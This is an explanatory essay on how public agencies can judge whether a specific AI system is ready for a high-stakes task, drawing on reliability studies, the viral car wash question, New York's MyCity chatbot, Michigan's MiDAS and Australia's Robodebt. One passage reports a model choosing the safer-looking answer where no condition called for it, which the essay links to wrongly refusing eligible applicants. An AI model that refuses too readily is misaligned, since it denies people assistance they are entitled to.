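# Judging whether AI is ready for a specific high-stakes government task

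## What a readiness judgement has to settle

A readiness judgement is a decision about whether a specific artificial intelligence (AI) system may take on a specific public task. Officials now face such decisions often because the leading systems are general-purpose, so one program can read a pay slip, summarise a medical file, translate a letter and write computer code. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes public institutions under pressure to adopt AI for service delivery, inspection, fraud detection, policy analysis and help with rulings on individual cases. Officials must approve each proposal, reject it or approve it with conditions, and somebody must be able to defend the decision afterwards.

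### The system, the task and the users

A readiness judgement has to be about a specific system, because judging "AI" in general is not useful and judging a well-known model by name is only a little more so. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An agency uses a system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. If two benefits offices buy the same model, but one connects it to the current rulebook and the other relies on what the model learned in training, they have different systems and should expect different error rates.

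A readiness judgement also depends on who will use the system. A caseworker with ten years' experience will probably notice when an answer cites a repealed rule, but an applicant probably won't. The judgement therefore has to name the system, the task and the users, and it no longer holds if any of these changes.

A task is one piece of work with a defined input, output and user, such as a caseworker checking whether a set of pay slips supports a declared income. A function is a public duty made up of many tasks. Running a food-assistance programme, for example, includes the pay-slip check, interviews, identity checks, the eligibility decision, the letter and the appeal. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 food-assistance applications a year, 70,000 of them from eligible people, and its managers are considering AI for the eligibility decision. The system might read pay slips very well but misapply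 the rule on irregular income. If the managers ask whether it is ready "for benefits", the answer will fit neither the pay-slip check nor the eligibility decision.

Judging the system also requires some terms from testing. The baseline is the measured performance of staff under the current process. For the invented agency, it includes the share of eligible applicants whom caseworkers wrongly turn away. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An example is a set of medical exam questions that a vendor might cite in a brochure for a health ministry. A pilot is a limited-time trial of the system in or near real work, such as six months in two district offices. Human review means that a person checks the output before it takes effect, as when a caseworker reads a draft refusal and then signs, changes or rejects it.

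### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best, while reliability is how consistently it does so across repeats, rewordings and ordinary cases. A system that drafts one flawless tax ruling in a demonstration has shown capability. To show reliability, it would have to produce the same correct ruling on different days, and whether the taxpayer writes "freelance" or "self-employed".

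The gap between the two can be large even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The paper then estimates from the six answers how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The average for the same five models was 85.8%.

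If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy per try would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The measured figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of questions. This is partly good news for an agency, which can try to identify those questions and keep the model away from them. The percentages don't transfer to a benefits office, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of recent models had got wrong, which makes the test unusually hard for machines. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try.

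Princeton researchers looked at reliability in AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields four things to measure apart from accuracy:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out the same way
- robustness, or whether performance survives a rephrased request or a failing database
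- predictability, or whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- safety, or how bad the failures are when they come

Their consistency measure is very different from accuracy. For each task they take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. Consistent failure scores well because an agency can plan around a kind of case that fails every time, but not around one that fails unpredictably.

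Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Recent models did judge their own chances of being right more accurately and broke fewer rules. The researchers acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow base, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a newer, more accurate model is not necessarily more reliable.

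### Uneven capability

AI capability is also uneven, with strong results on some tasks and weak results on others that people find similar or easier. The popular name for this, the "jagged frontier", dates from September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reported an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. A journal published the study in March 2026, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute summarised it in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

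The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. In an exercise on inventing a product and bringing it to market, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. The other exercise was a brand strategy case that required comparing spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and the overview. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the hints, and consultants tended to follow its analysis to the wrong conclusion.

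GPT-4 is long out of date, and its failure on one case is not evidence about the models of late 2026. What the result shows about people remains more relevant. The participants were experienced professionals with an incentive to do well, the work was close to their daily routine, and they had no indication which exercise was the dangerous one.

Bengio and colleagues, advised by over 100 experts, still called AI performance "jagged" in February 2026. They found that leading systems excelled at some difficult tasks but had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from simple mistakes during long tasks. Performance also varies with language and culture. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia, which should worry any office that serves recent immigrants.

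Parts of that list are already becoming outdated. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* rightly includes change over time in its definition. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement from November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, against 87.2% for people. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, it scored 85.6% against 71.3%. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. In the same month, though, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers on their easy test to visual perception. An official who relies on a published list of AI's weak spots will, within months, underestimate AI on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

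An average score doesn't solve the problem either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a work of economic theory, compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the questions it can answer correctly. Suppose the spans alternate between two metres, which is safe, and eight metres, which sags. The average span is five metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to one and four metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In the model, users therefore run into larger gaps than the average gap would suggest. A user who can see the pylons can cross the short spans, avoid the long ones, and so benefit from a bridge that would be too risky to cross blind. For a public agency, seeing the pylons means having evidence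 about its own task.

### What makes a public task high-stakes

How much evidence an agency needs depends on the consequences of an error. Xavier proposes that public bodies sort each use of AI by type of risk, by the sensitivity of the sector (such as justice, health, taxation or benefits) and by whether errors are reversible. In practice, a few features make a task high-stakes, and a single one can be enough.

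The most obvious thing that makes a task high-stakes is legal effect on a person. Refusing someone food assistance takes away something the law grants them, while a clumsy meeting summary does not. A task can also be high-stakes because its harm is hard to undo, even if it has no legal effect. A storm forecast doesn't determine anyone's rights, but correcting a wrong one afterward doesn't help the people who stayed in the storm's path. Even if an agency later pays a family the assistance it wrongly refused, the family has already gone a month without it.

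A caseworker who misreads a rule affects only that caseworker's cases, but an AI system that misreads it repeats the mistake in every similar case. At the invented agency, an error that touches 1% of applications reaches 1,000 households a year. A bank customer who dislikes the bank's chatbot can change banks, but these households can't apply for food assistance anywhere else.

A readiness judgement must also consider any duty to give reasons. Where the law obliges an agency to explain a decision, the applicant needs the true grounds to contest it, so a system that reaches the right outcome but gives an invented justification has failed at the task. Bengio and colleagues list legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents among the documented failures of current systems, so this risk is real.

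These features belong to tasks, and the same agency will have tasks of both kinds. They also limit what an agency can conclude from an accuracy figure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine on average.

### The three verdicts and the two ways to be wrong

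A readiness verdict is one of three: ready, ready under limits, or not ready. "Ready" means the named system may do the named task now, with the supervision the agency gives any of its processes. "Ready under limits" means it may do the task within stated conditions. The invented agency might let the system handle only applicants with a single employer, or let it approve applications but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. "Not ready" means it may not do the task now. Because the systems change quickly, a "not ready" verdict needs a date and a note of what evidence would change it.

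The same system can be ready in one setting and not in another, depending on the people and procedures around it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output first, but unacceptable acting alone. Human review may not be enough, though. The consultants were free to overrule GPT-4, and many of them didn't. I think it is a mistake in principle to treat "ready under limits" as the cautious compromise when the evidence is thin, because an agency needs evidence that the limits work, which can be as hard to get as evidence about the system.

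A readiness judgement can be wrong by letting a system in too early or by keeping out one that is better than the present service. Suppose the system at the invented agency would wrongly refuse two more eligible applicants in every hundred than the caseworkers do. Adopting it would then deny food assistance to 1,400 more eligible households a year. If it would instead wrongly refuse two fewer in every hundred, rejecting it would leave the same number of eligible households without assistance, and the harm to them would be just as great.

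The better-known examples of harm come from adopting AI too early. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Such errors have an identifiable cause, and an agency that watches for them can switch the system off. Until it does, the system repeats them in every similar case, and staff may lose the practice they need to take the work back.

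Wrongly refusing a system is much harder to notice, because the resulting harm looks like the ordinary failures of the existing service. Gans shows how this mistake can happen even when everyone is careful. If users can't tell where a tool is reliable, fear of rare but serious failures can lead them to avoid it altogether, including on tasks where it would help. The harm may also be uneven. In the consultants' experiment, people in the lower half on an initial skills test improved by 31% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half by 11%. If that pattern held in a benefits office, a mistaken refusal would do the most harm where the service is weakest.

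It is still reasonable to lean towards caution. An agency knows roughly how its caseworkers fail and has supervisors and appeals designed around those failures, but it has no such experience with a new system. The argument for caution is strongest when a task is new to AI and errors are hard to reverse, and it weakens as evidence comes in. It never justifies leaving the present service unmeasured, because an agency without a baseline can't know whether it is moving too early or waiting too long. Xavier warns against both passively waiting for certainty and accelerating uncritically under procurement or political pressure, and adds that agencies tend to swing between underuse and uncontrolled experiments when nobody is clearly responsible.

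## What demonstrations and viral failures can show

Officials have usually seen AI succeed or fail at something before they judge whether it is ready for a task. A vendor may have shown them a system summarising a 60-page case file in seconds, or a newspaper may have printed a chatbot's absurd answer to a simple question. Both are evidence, but people tend to read too much into them in fairly predictable ways.

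### How people generalise from one answer

We can learn a lot about what else a person can do from how they perform on one task. Someone who solves hard equations can nearly always add. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, a habit they call human projection.

The first experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly, against 67% for the average person, and its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found a problem. The researchers then paid 911 participants according to how well they predicted ChatGPT's results. Participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, although they relied on human difficulty only about half as much as a separate group did when predicting another person's results. Seeing ChatGPT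 fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, and seeing it solve a hard problem raised them more than seeing it solve an easy one.

In a second experiment, 117 participants each chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants were still giving it every problem after 60 rounds, and 55% had found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as a nameless "black box", those shares were 15% and 73%.

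The researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current and expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated useless. Half saw errors that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw equally useless but stranger errors, comparable to recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Trust fell 75% more in the second group, and 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the first. Only 1.3% of the second group then used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the first, but this evidence is weaker because the groups had only about six and fifteen users. The strange errors drove people away from a tool whose answers parents had mostly rated highly useful.

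A success can also mislead. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed how likely they thought it was to get another right. They collected 18,972 such judgements over 79 tasks and used them to work out which questions people would give to which models. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes mattered little, but could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

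An example from the paper explains this apparent paradox. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but a user who has watched it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If that user's questions divide evenly among the three kinds, the model will get a third wrong. The user of the first model gives it only arithmetic and sees no errors.

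People may also expect too much of an AI before they have seen it perform. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), people answered sets of twelve trivia questions and guessed how another player would do. Participants who received no feedback expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less across topics than a person's, although AI's uneven capabilities suggest it would vary more.

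Not every study finds that mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

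Anthis and colleagues suggest that their participants could see clearly where the tool failed, and that people don't mind a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. Before bidding, participants also saw a summary of the results that included the percentage of errors. Someone who sees a screenshot of a failure learns neither the pattern of errors nor how common they are. If this explanation is right, an official who also knows the tool's error rate will probably judge a striking failure more sensibly, but the study didn't test that directly.

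How hard people find a task is also a poor guide to how well current models will do it. In the test of easy questions described earlier, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do better on the types of question that people found harder (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). Models almost always got logical deduction right, where people were least accurate, but did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The test is so hard for models that it probably exaggerates the reversal, but an agency that plans to process photographed pay slips still shouldn't assume that reading them is the easy part.

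### The car wash question

The best-known AI failure of 2026 came in February, when a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models, then tested the question more systematically. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it once to each of 53 models, and 11 answered "drive". When he asked each model ten more times, only 5 were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never. One model passed the first test by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. In all ten later runs it gave much the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and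 71.5% chose "drive". The wrong answers from the other 2,850 do not show that those people are unfit to decide benefit claims.

The result also depends heavily on how the model is set up. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times in each of six configurations. The model was never right without instructions and always right with a full set, which included an instruction to state the situation and the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that a newer Claude model given similar instructions alone was right 100 times out of 100, but only 0% to 30% of the time when those instructions were inside a longer prompt of the kind a real product uses.

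The product around the model matters too. Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, ran the question in consumer apps in May 2026, and 21 of 51 runs failed outright. Four versions of GPT gave the same wrong answer, word for word, when he switched off "thinking", the setting that lets a model reason before it replies. One of them answered correctly through Microsoft's Copilot, although he had also added instructions there to stop it searching other files. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, traced most failures to smaller models and to models with thinking switched off. A headline that "AI" fails the car wash test therefore leaves out which model, product and settings were used, and an agency would need to know all three.

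Newer models do much better on the original question. Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* reports one answer each from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, all in use by the summer of 2026. All four answered "drive", and Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question". Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, points out that once an example is all over Reddit, models learn it. A correct answer to a famous question may therefore show only that the model has learned that example.

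Less famous versions of the car wash question are a better check. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 and early 2026 on 100 everyday scenarios with a similar hidden condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The best models available now would probably do better, but their answers about the car wash are not good evidence of that.

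Li and colleagues also made a version of each scenario in which the hidden condition no longer applied, as when someone goes to the car wash to buy a gift card. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on essentially all of the original scenarios, but in 18% of the altered ones it still chose the action that the condition would have required. The people who checked the scenarios did this about 10% of the time. A model can therefore pass such a test partly through a habit of choosing the safer-looking answer. If a system correctly refuses every ineligible applicant in a vendor's demonstration to the invented benefits agency, it may be applying the rules properly, or it may refuse too readily. The agency could tell only by also testing it on similar applicants who are eligible.

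### How selection weakens the evidence

A failure goes viral because somebody picked it out. If an assistant handles a million requests a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it will make 100 mistakes a day. If it gets one in 100 wrong, it will make 10,000. In both cases, someone is practically certain to find an absurd answer to share. Even with one error per million requests, the assistant would make at least one mistake on about 63% of days.

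The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the system is bad than if it is good. A single viral failure is almost equally likely either way, so it should hardly change an official's mind.

Cases drawn at random are far stronger evidence than the screenshot because nobody chose them for their outcome. Suppose the agency runs the system on 100 randomly drawn past applications and finds exactly 5 errors. The chance of this result is 18.0% if the true error rate is 5% and 0.29% if it is 1%, so the result is about 62 times likelier under the higher rate. An official who had thought the 1% rate ten times more plausible should now think the 5% rate about six times more plausible.

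Researchers select failures as well, usually for good reasons. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions whose premises are impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They tried candidate questions on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote the rest to hide the problem better. The best of the 12 models they tested handled 54.8% of the questions properly. Wu and colleagues say the test exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use, so its results aren't error rates for ordinary questions.

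Demonstrations have the same problem, except that the vendor does the choosing. If a system drafts an acceptable decision letter half the time and the vendor shows the best of five attempts, the audience will see an acceptable letter 97% of the time. With a system that succeeds 95% of the time, they will almost always see one. An acceptable letter is only about 1.03 times as likely with the better system, so seeing one barely helps the audience distinguish the two.

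Choosing the inputs can do even more than retakes to make a system look capable. If a system handles only applicants with a single employer, a vendor can show three such applicants, succeed on the first attempt each time and say nothing false. The audience learns only how the system performs on the simplest part of the task.

A demonstration is still evidence of capability, which is useful if officials doubted that any AI could do the work. Officials can make it much more informative by bringing ten past cases drawn at random and asking the vendor to run each one once in front of them. A system with a 95% success rate would get all ten right about 60% of the time, while one with a 50% rate would do so about once in a thousand attempts. A vendor may reasonably object that its system first needs configuring for the agency's rules. The agency can allow time for that, as long as the vendor doesn't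 see the ten cases.

### When one failure is informative: MyCity

Some failures deserve much more weight than the car wash. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on MyCity, its online portal, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot gave wrong answers to ordinary questions of that kind. It said that landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three, with narrow exceptions.

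The most important difference is that the reporters asked questions the city's system was meant to answer. A landlord asking about vouchers is the kind of user the city had in mind, and a wrong answer could lead the landlord to break the law and a tenant to lose a home. Advice on car washes is not a government task, and a model's failure there doesn't show how it would handle income rules.

The reporters also had far fewer chances to find an error than a million users have. Suppose they asked 50 questions and got three wrong answers. A chatbot that made independent errors at a rate of one in 1,000 questions would do at least this badly in about one of every 50,000 such attempts. The reporters may have asked more questions, and reporters look for trouble, but it is unlikely that the chatbot was reliable for any plausible number of questions. The errors also covered housing, wages and payments,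 so no single odd phrase could account for them. Within days, Associated Press reporters got more unlawful advice from the chatbot, including that an employer could fire a worker who complained of sexual harassment.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. Mayor Eric Adams defended this as the normal way to improve new technology. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money. The warnings were a weak remedy, because the people who most need the chatbot don't know the law and so can't tell which answers to doubt. The city would have lost little by judging the chatbot not ready earlier, since the official pages it drew on were already online.

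### What to do with a reported failure

An agency can't investigate every screenshot, but in an afternoon it can check the ones that look relevant to its task. Suppose a benefits agency is considering a system when a post circulates in which a chatbot adds up four weekly pay slips and calls the total a month's income. A month averages about 4.33 weeks, so someone who earns $500 a week has a monthly income of about $2,167, not $2,000. If the income limit is $2,100, the error would lead the agency to approve someone who isn't entitled to assistance.

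The first step is to reproduce the failure on the system the agency would use, with the agency's own instructions, rulebook and settings. The car wash results show how much these matter, and a test in the free version of the same model could make the system look better or worse than it is. Failures seen in another vendor's model are still worth testing, because different models can fail in the same way. In one family of spatial puzzles in the test by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, while almost all of them solved the other three.

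Next, staff should repeat the question and reword it. One correct answer proves little, and even twenty are weak evidence, because a system that fails 10% of the time would still answer all twenty correctly about 12% of the time. Rewording shows whether the problem is narrow or broad. Among the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, most question families with any failure had only one failing question out of four, and the models answered the other three correctly on every try. Staff could change the names, the amounts and the order of the slips. They should also try an applicant who is paid monthly, for whom one slip is a month's income, in case the system has learned to multiply everything by 4.33.

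The agency should then check whether the trigger for the failure occurs in its task, and how often. If 30,000 of its 100,000 applicants are paid weekly and the system makes this error on 5% of them, it will miscalculate 1,500 incomes a year, which is a serious problem. If the trigger is a riddle or a photograph of coffee mugs, the agency can note the failure and move on. But sometimes a silly failure resembles a serious one that could occur in the task. A model that overlooks the need to bring the car might also tell an applicant to email a copy of a document when the office must see the original.

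Finally, whether or not the system failed, the agency should add the relevant questions to its test set, in several wordings of its own in case the model has learned the famous wording. It can then rerun them whenever the vendor updates the model. Horrocks found that one company's app answered the car wash question correctly in two of its three modes in March and in none of them in May, after the company had replaced the default model. The agency should keep these questions separate from the cases it draws at random, because somebody chose them for being hard and they would distort the measured error rate.

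## Defining the task, the current error rate and the cost of errors

To judge whether a reported failure matters, an agency needs to write down the task it wants the AI to do, measure how often its own staff get that task wrong, and work out how much harm each kind of mistake does. It can do all of this before it speaks to a vendor.

### From a function to a list of tasks

The best way to split a function into tasks is to watch people do the work, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) did at Colorado's unemployment insurance office for *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. A claim there begins with a worker's account of why their job ended. The state notifies the employer, who may dispute the account. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, sends follow-up questions to one or both sides, sometimes over several weeks, and then applies the law. Either side can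 appeal to an administrative law judge.

The researchers sat with adjudicators and learned that many kept private spreadsheets of questions, which they searched, pasted from and edited for each claim. New staff found good questions hard to write. The researchers therefore built a system that suggests topics and drafts questions but leaves the decision on the claim to the adjudicator. This lowers the stakes a great deal, because an adjudicator can delete a poor question in seconds, while a wrong decision can leave someone without an income. The drafts can still do harm, since an adjudicator who relies on them may never ask the question that would have shown the worker was entitled.

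For each task, the agency should record the input, the output, who acts on the output and how soon, and how an affected person can challenge it. Four of the tasks at the invented food-assistance agency might look like this:

| Task | Input | Output | Who acts on it, and when | How an applicant can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-slip check | Pay slips and declared income | Monthly income, with any mismatch | Caseworker, the same day | Send more proof before the decision |
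| Interview preparation | Application and documents | List of questions | Caseworker, at the interview | Correct the record in the interview |
| Eligibility decision | Checked file and rulebook | Approval or refusal | Payments office, within 30 days of the application | Appeal to a hearing |
| Decision letter | Decision and its grounds | Letter | Applicant, on receipt | Ask for a corrected letter, or appeal |

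A caseworker has a fair chance of catching an error in the pay-slip check because the slips are to hand. If the eligibility decision is wrong, a family has to organise an appeal while short of food. Errors in the letter also do harm, even though writing it looks like clerical work, because an applicant given the wrong reason for a refusal will gather evidence on the wrong point.

### Whether to use AI for the task at all

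Some laws reserve a decision for a particular kind of official. US federal law, for example, requires states to use staff hired under civil-service merit rules to certify households for food assistance, so a state that let software refuse applicants by itself would be in a weak legal position. In Australia, a majority of the Federal Court held in 2018 that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer, who had relied on the letter, could not hold the tax office to it. An agency's lawyers need to determine whether the law allows software to make the decision in each task, and other legal duties apply even where it does.

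AI may be lawful and still be the wrong tool. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, recommend four steps:

1. Identify the most pressing problems and set measurable goals for them.
2. List possible solutions, including ones without AI.
3. Assess whether AI is viable, and only then compare it with the alternatives.
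4. Publish the reasoning.

The assessment in step three covers the evidence for this system in this use, the quality of the data, the agency's own preparedness and the results of any risk assessment. The guide also lists red flags that should halt the work at least until the agency learns more, such as a vendor refusing to answer a question because the answer is proprietary.

Agencies are probably most tempted to skip step two. Srinivasan and Laird's alternatives to an AI fraud detector include simple rules that flag odd entries, better software for human reviewers, and two-factor authentication to stop people claiming in someone else's name. The benefits agency might prevent some income errors by asking on the application form whether the applicant is paid weekly or monthly.

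The guide's rules of thumb about what AI does well date from March 2025. Its general warning about complex environments is less useful now that AI agents complete long, complicated tasks. Its warning against predicting social outcomes, such as whether a parent will abuse a child, has held up better, because a case file contains little information about the future, however good the model that reads it.

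The *AI Readiness Scorecard* from the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal public servants, is quicker to use. A team fills in a separate card for each task. Five yes-or-no questions measure how well the task suits AI: whether it is repetitive, involves a lot of data, depends on finding patterns and produces templated content, and whether non-AI solutions have already failed. Four or five yeses mean "proceed", two or three mean "pause", and fewer mean "pivot" to something else. Other parts of the card score the severity of the problem and the quality of the process and data, and check which formal assessments are mandatory.

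The benefits agency's pay-slip check would probably score four, if the agency had already tried simpler fixes. The eligibility decision might score only two. It is repetitive and involves a lot of data, but it mostly consists of applying written rules to facts, which ordinary software might be able to do.

The card is good for discarding weak ideas early, but it can't show whether an AI is ready, because the fit score doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong or what happens to people when it is. It also adds the process and data scores together, so a task with a perfect process and no usable data gets three out of six and a "pause". The school says the card doesn't replace a formal risk assessment.

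Estimates of how much government work AI could do have the same weakness on a larger scale. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, estimated that central government handles about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year and that 84% of them are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work. In the same year the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had GPT-4 rate descriptions of public-sector workers' tasks and estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of them.

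Such estimates can help a government decide where to look first. But the researchers judged kinds of work, and didn't test a specific system on real cases and count its mistakes. The estimates also count every minute of work equally. If AI could do 84% of the work on a food-assistance application, the other 16% might include the judgement about irregular income that causes most wrongful refusals. A task can also be easy to automate even though it shouldn't exist in its current form.

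### Michigan and Robodebt

Two well-known automated systems for public benefits failed because their tasks were badly defined. Both were far simpler than today's AI, but a better model would not have prevented either failure.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated mismatches as signs of fraud. Fraud requires intent, but a mismatch can come from a payroll typo or from the system's own practice of spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. MiDAS sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and if someone didn't answer, it could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Magesh and colleagues put the number of people falsely accused at more than 20,000, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. When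 the state later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, it overturned about 93% of them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took the annual income in tax office records and divided it by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with pay slips from years earlier.

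The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. Even an accurate calculation couldn't have worked, because nobody can work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total. Anyone who had written the input and the required output side by side, as in the table above, would have had a good chance of noticing this.

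### Grading the errors

An overall error rate counts all mistakes equally, so the agency also has to grade the mistakes each task can produce. It should consider how severe a mistake is, whether the agency can reverse it, how many people it affects, how likely somebody is to notice it, and whether it makes similar mistakes more likely.

A wrongful refusal of food assistance does severe harm that can be only partly reversed. The family knows about the refusal and can appeal, though people who trust the refusal letter won't. A wrongful approval can also harm the family. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) point out in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that US households usually have to repay benefits they should not have received, even when the mistake wasn't theirs. The debt can grow for months because nobody has much reason to report the error. The agency must decide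 openly how much weight each kind of error deserves before it judges whether the AI is ready.

The last thing to consider is whether errors are correlated, which is where AI differs most from a group of officials. Suppose 40 caseworkers share the work equally and 10,000 applicants a year have irregular income. One caseworker who misreads the rule on irregular income affects 250 people a year, while an AI system that misreads it affects all 10,000.

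Correlated errors are also harder to notice. A supervisor can spot a caseworker who refuses twice as many people as the others, but has no such comparison when a single system makes all the decisions. A family that a caseworker wrongly refuses may reapply and get a different caseworker, whereas the same system would probably refuse them again. If the agency also used the system to screen appeals, the system could repeat the mistake there. Srinivasan and Laird describe a fraud detector that California bought during the COVID-19 pandemic. It led to the invalidation of 1.1 million benefit claims, more than half of which were legitimate.

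However, correlated errors are easier to repair. After finding the fault, the agency can correct it in one place and rerun past cases to identify everyone affected, which it can't do when 40 people each make different mistakes.

Agencies staffed by people can make correlated errors too, if a form or an instruction is wrong. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports federal data on Californians denied unemployment benefits for earning too little. In 2023 the state reconsidered about 30,000 of these denials without applying its rule on more recent wages, and about 90% of those denials were improper. The estimate comes from only 27 sampled cases, but such a high rate suggests a faulty procedure more than careless individuals.

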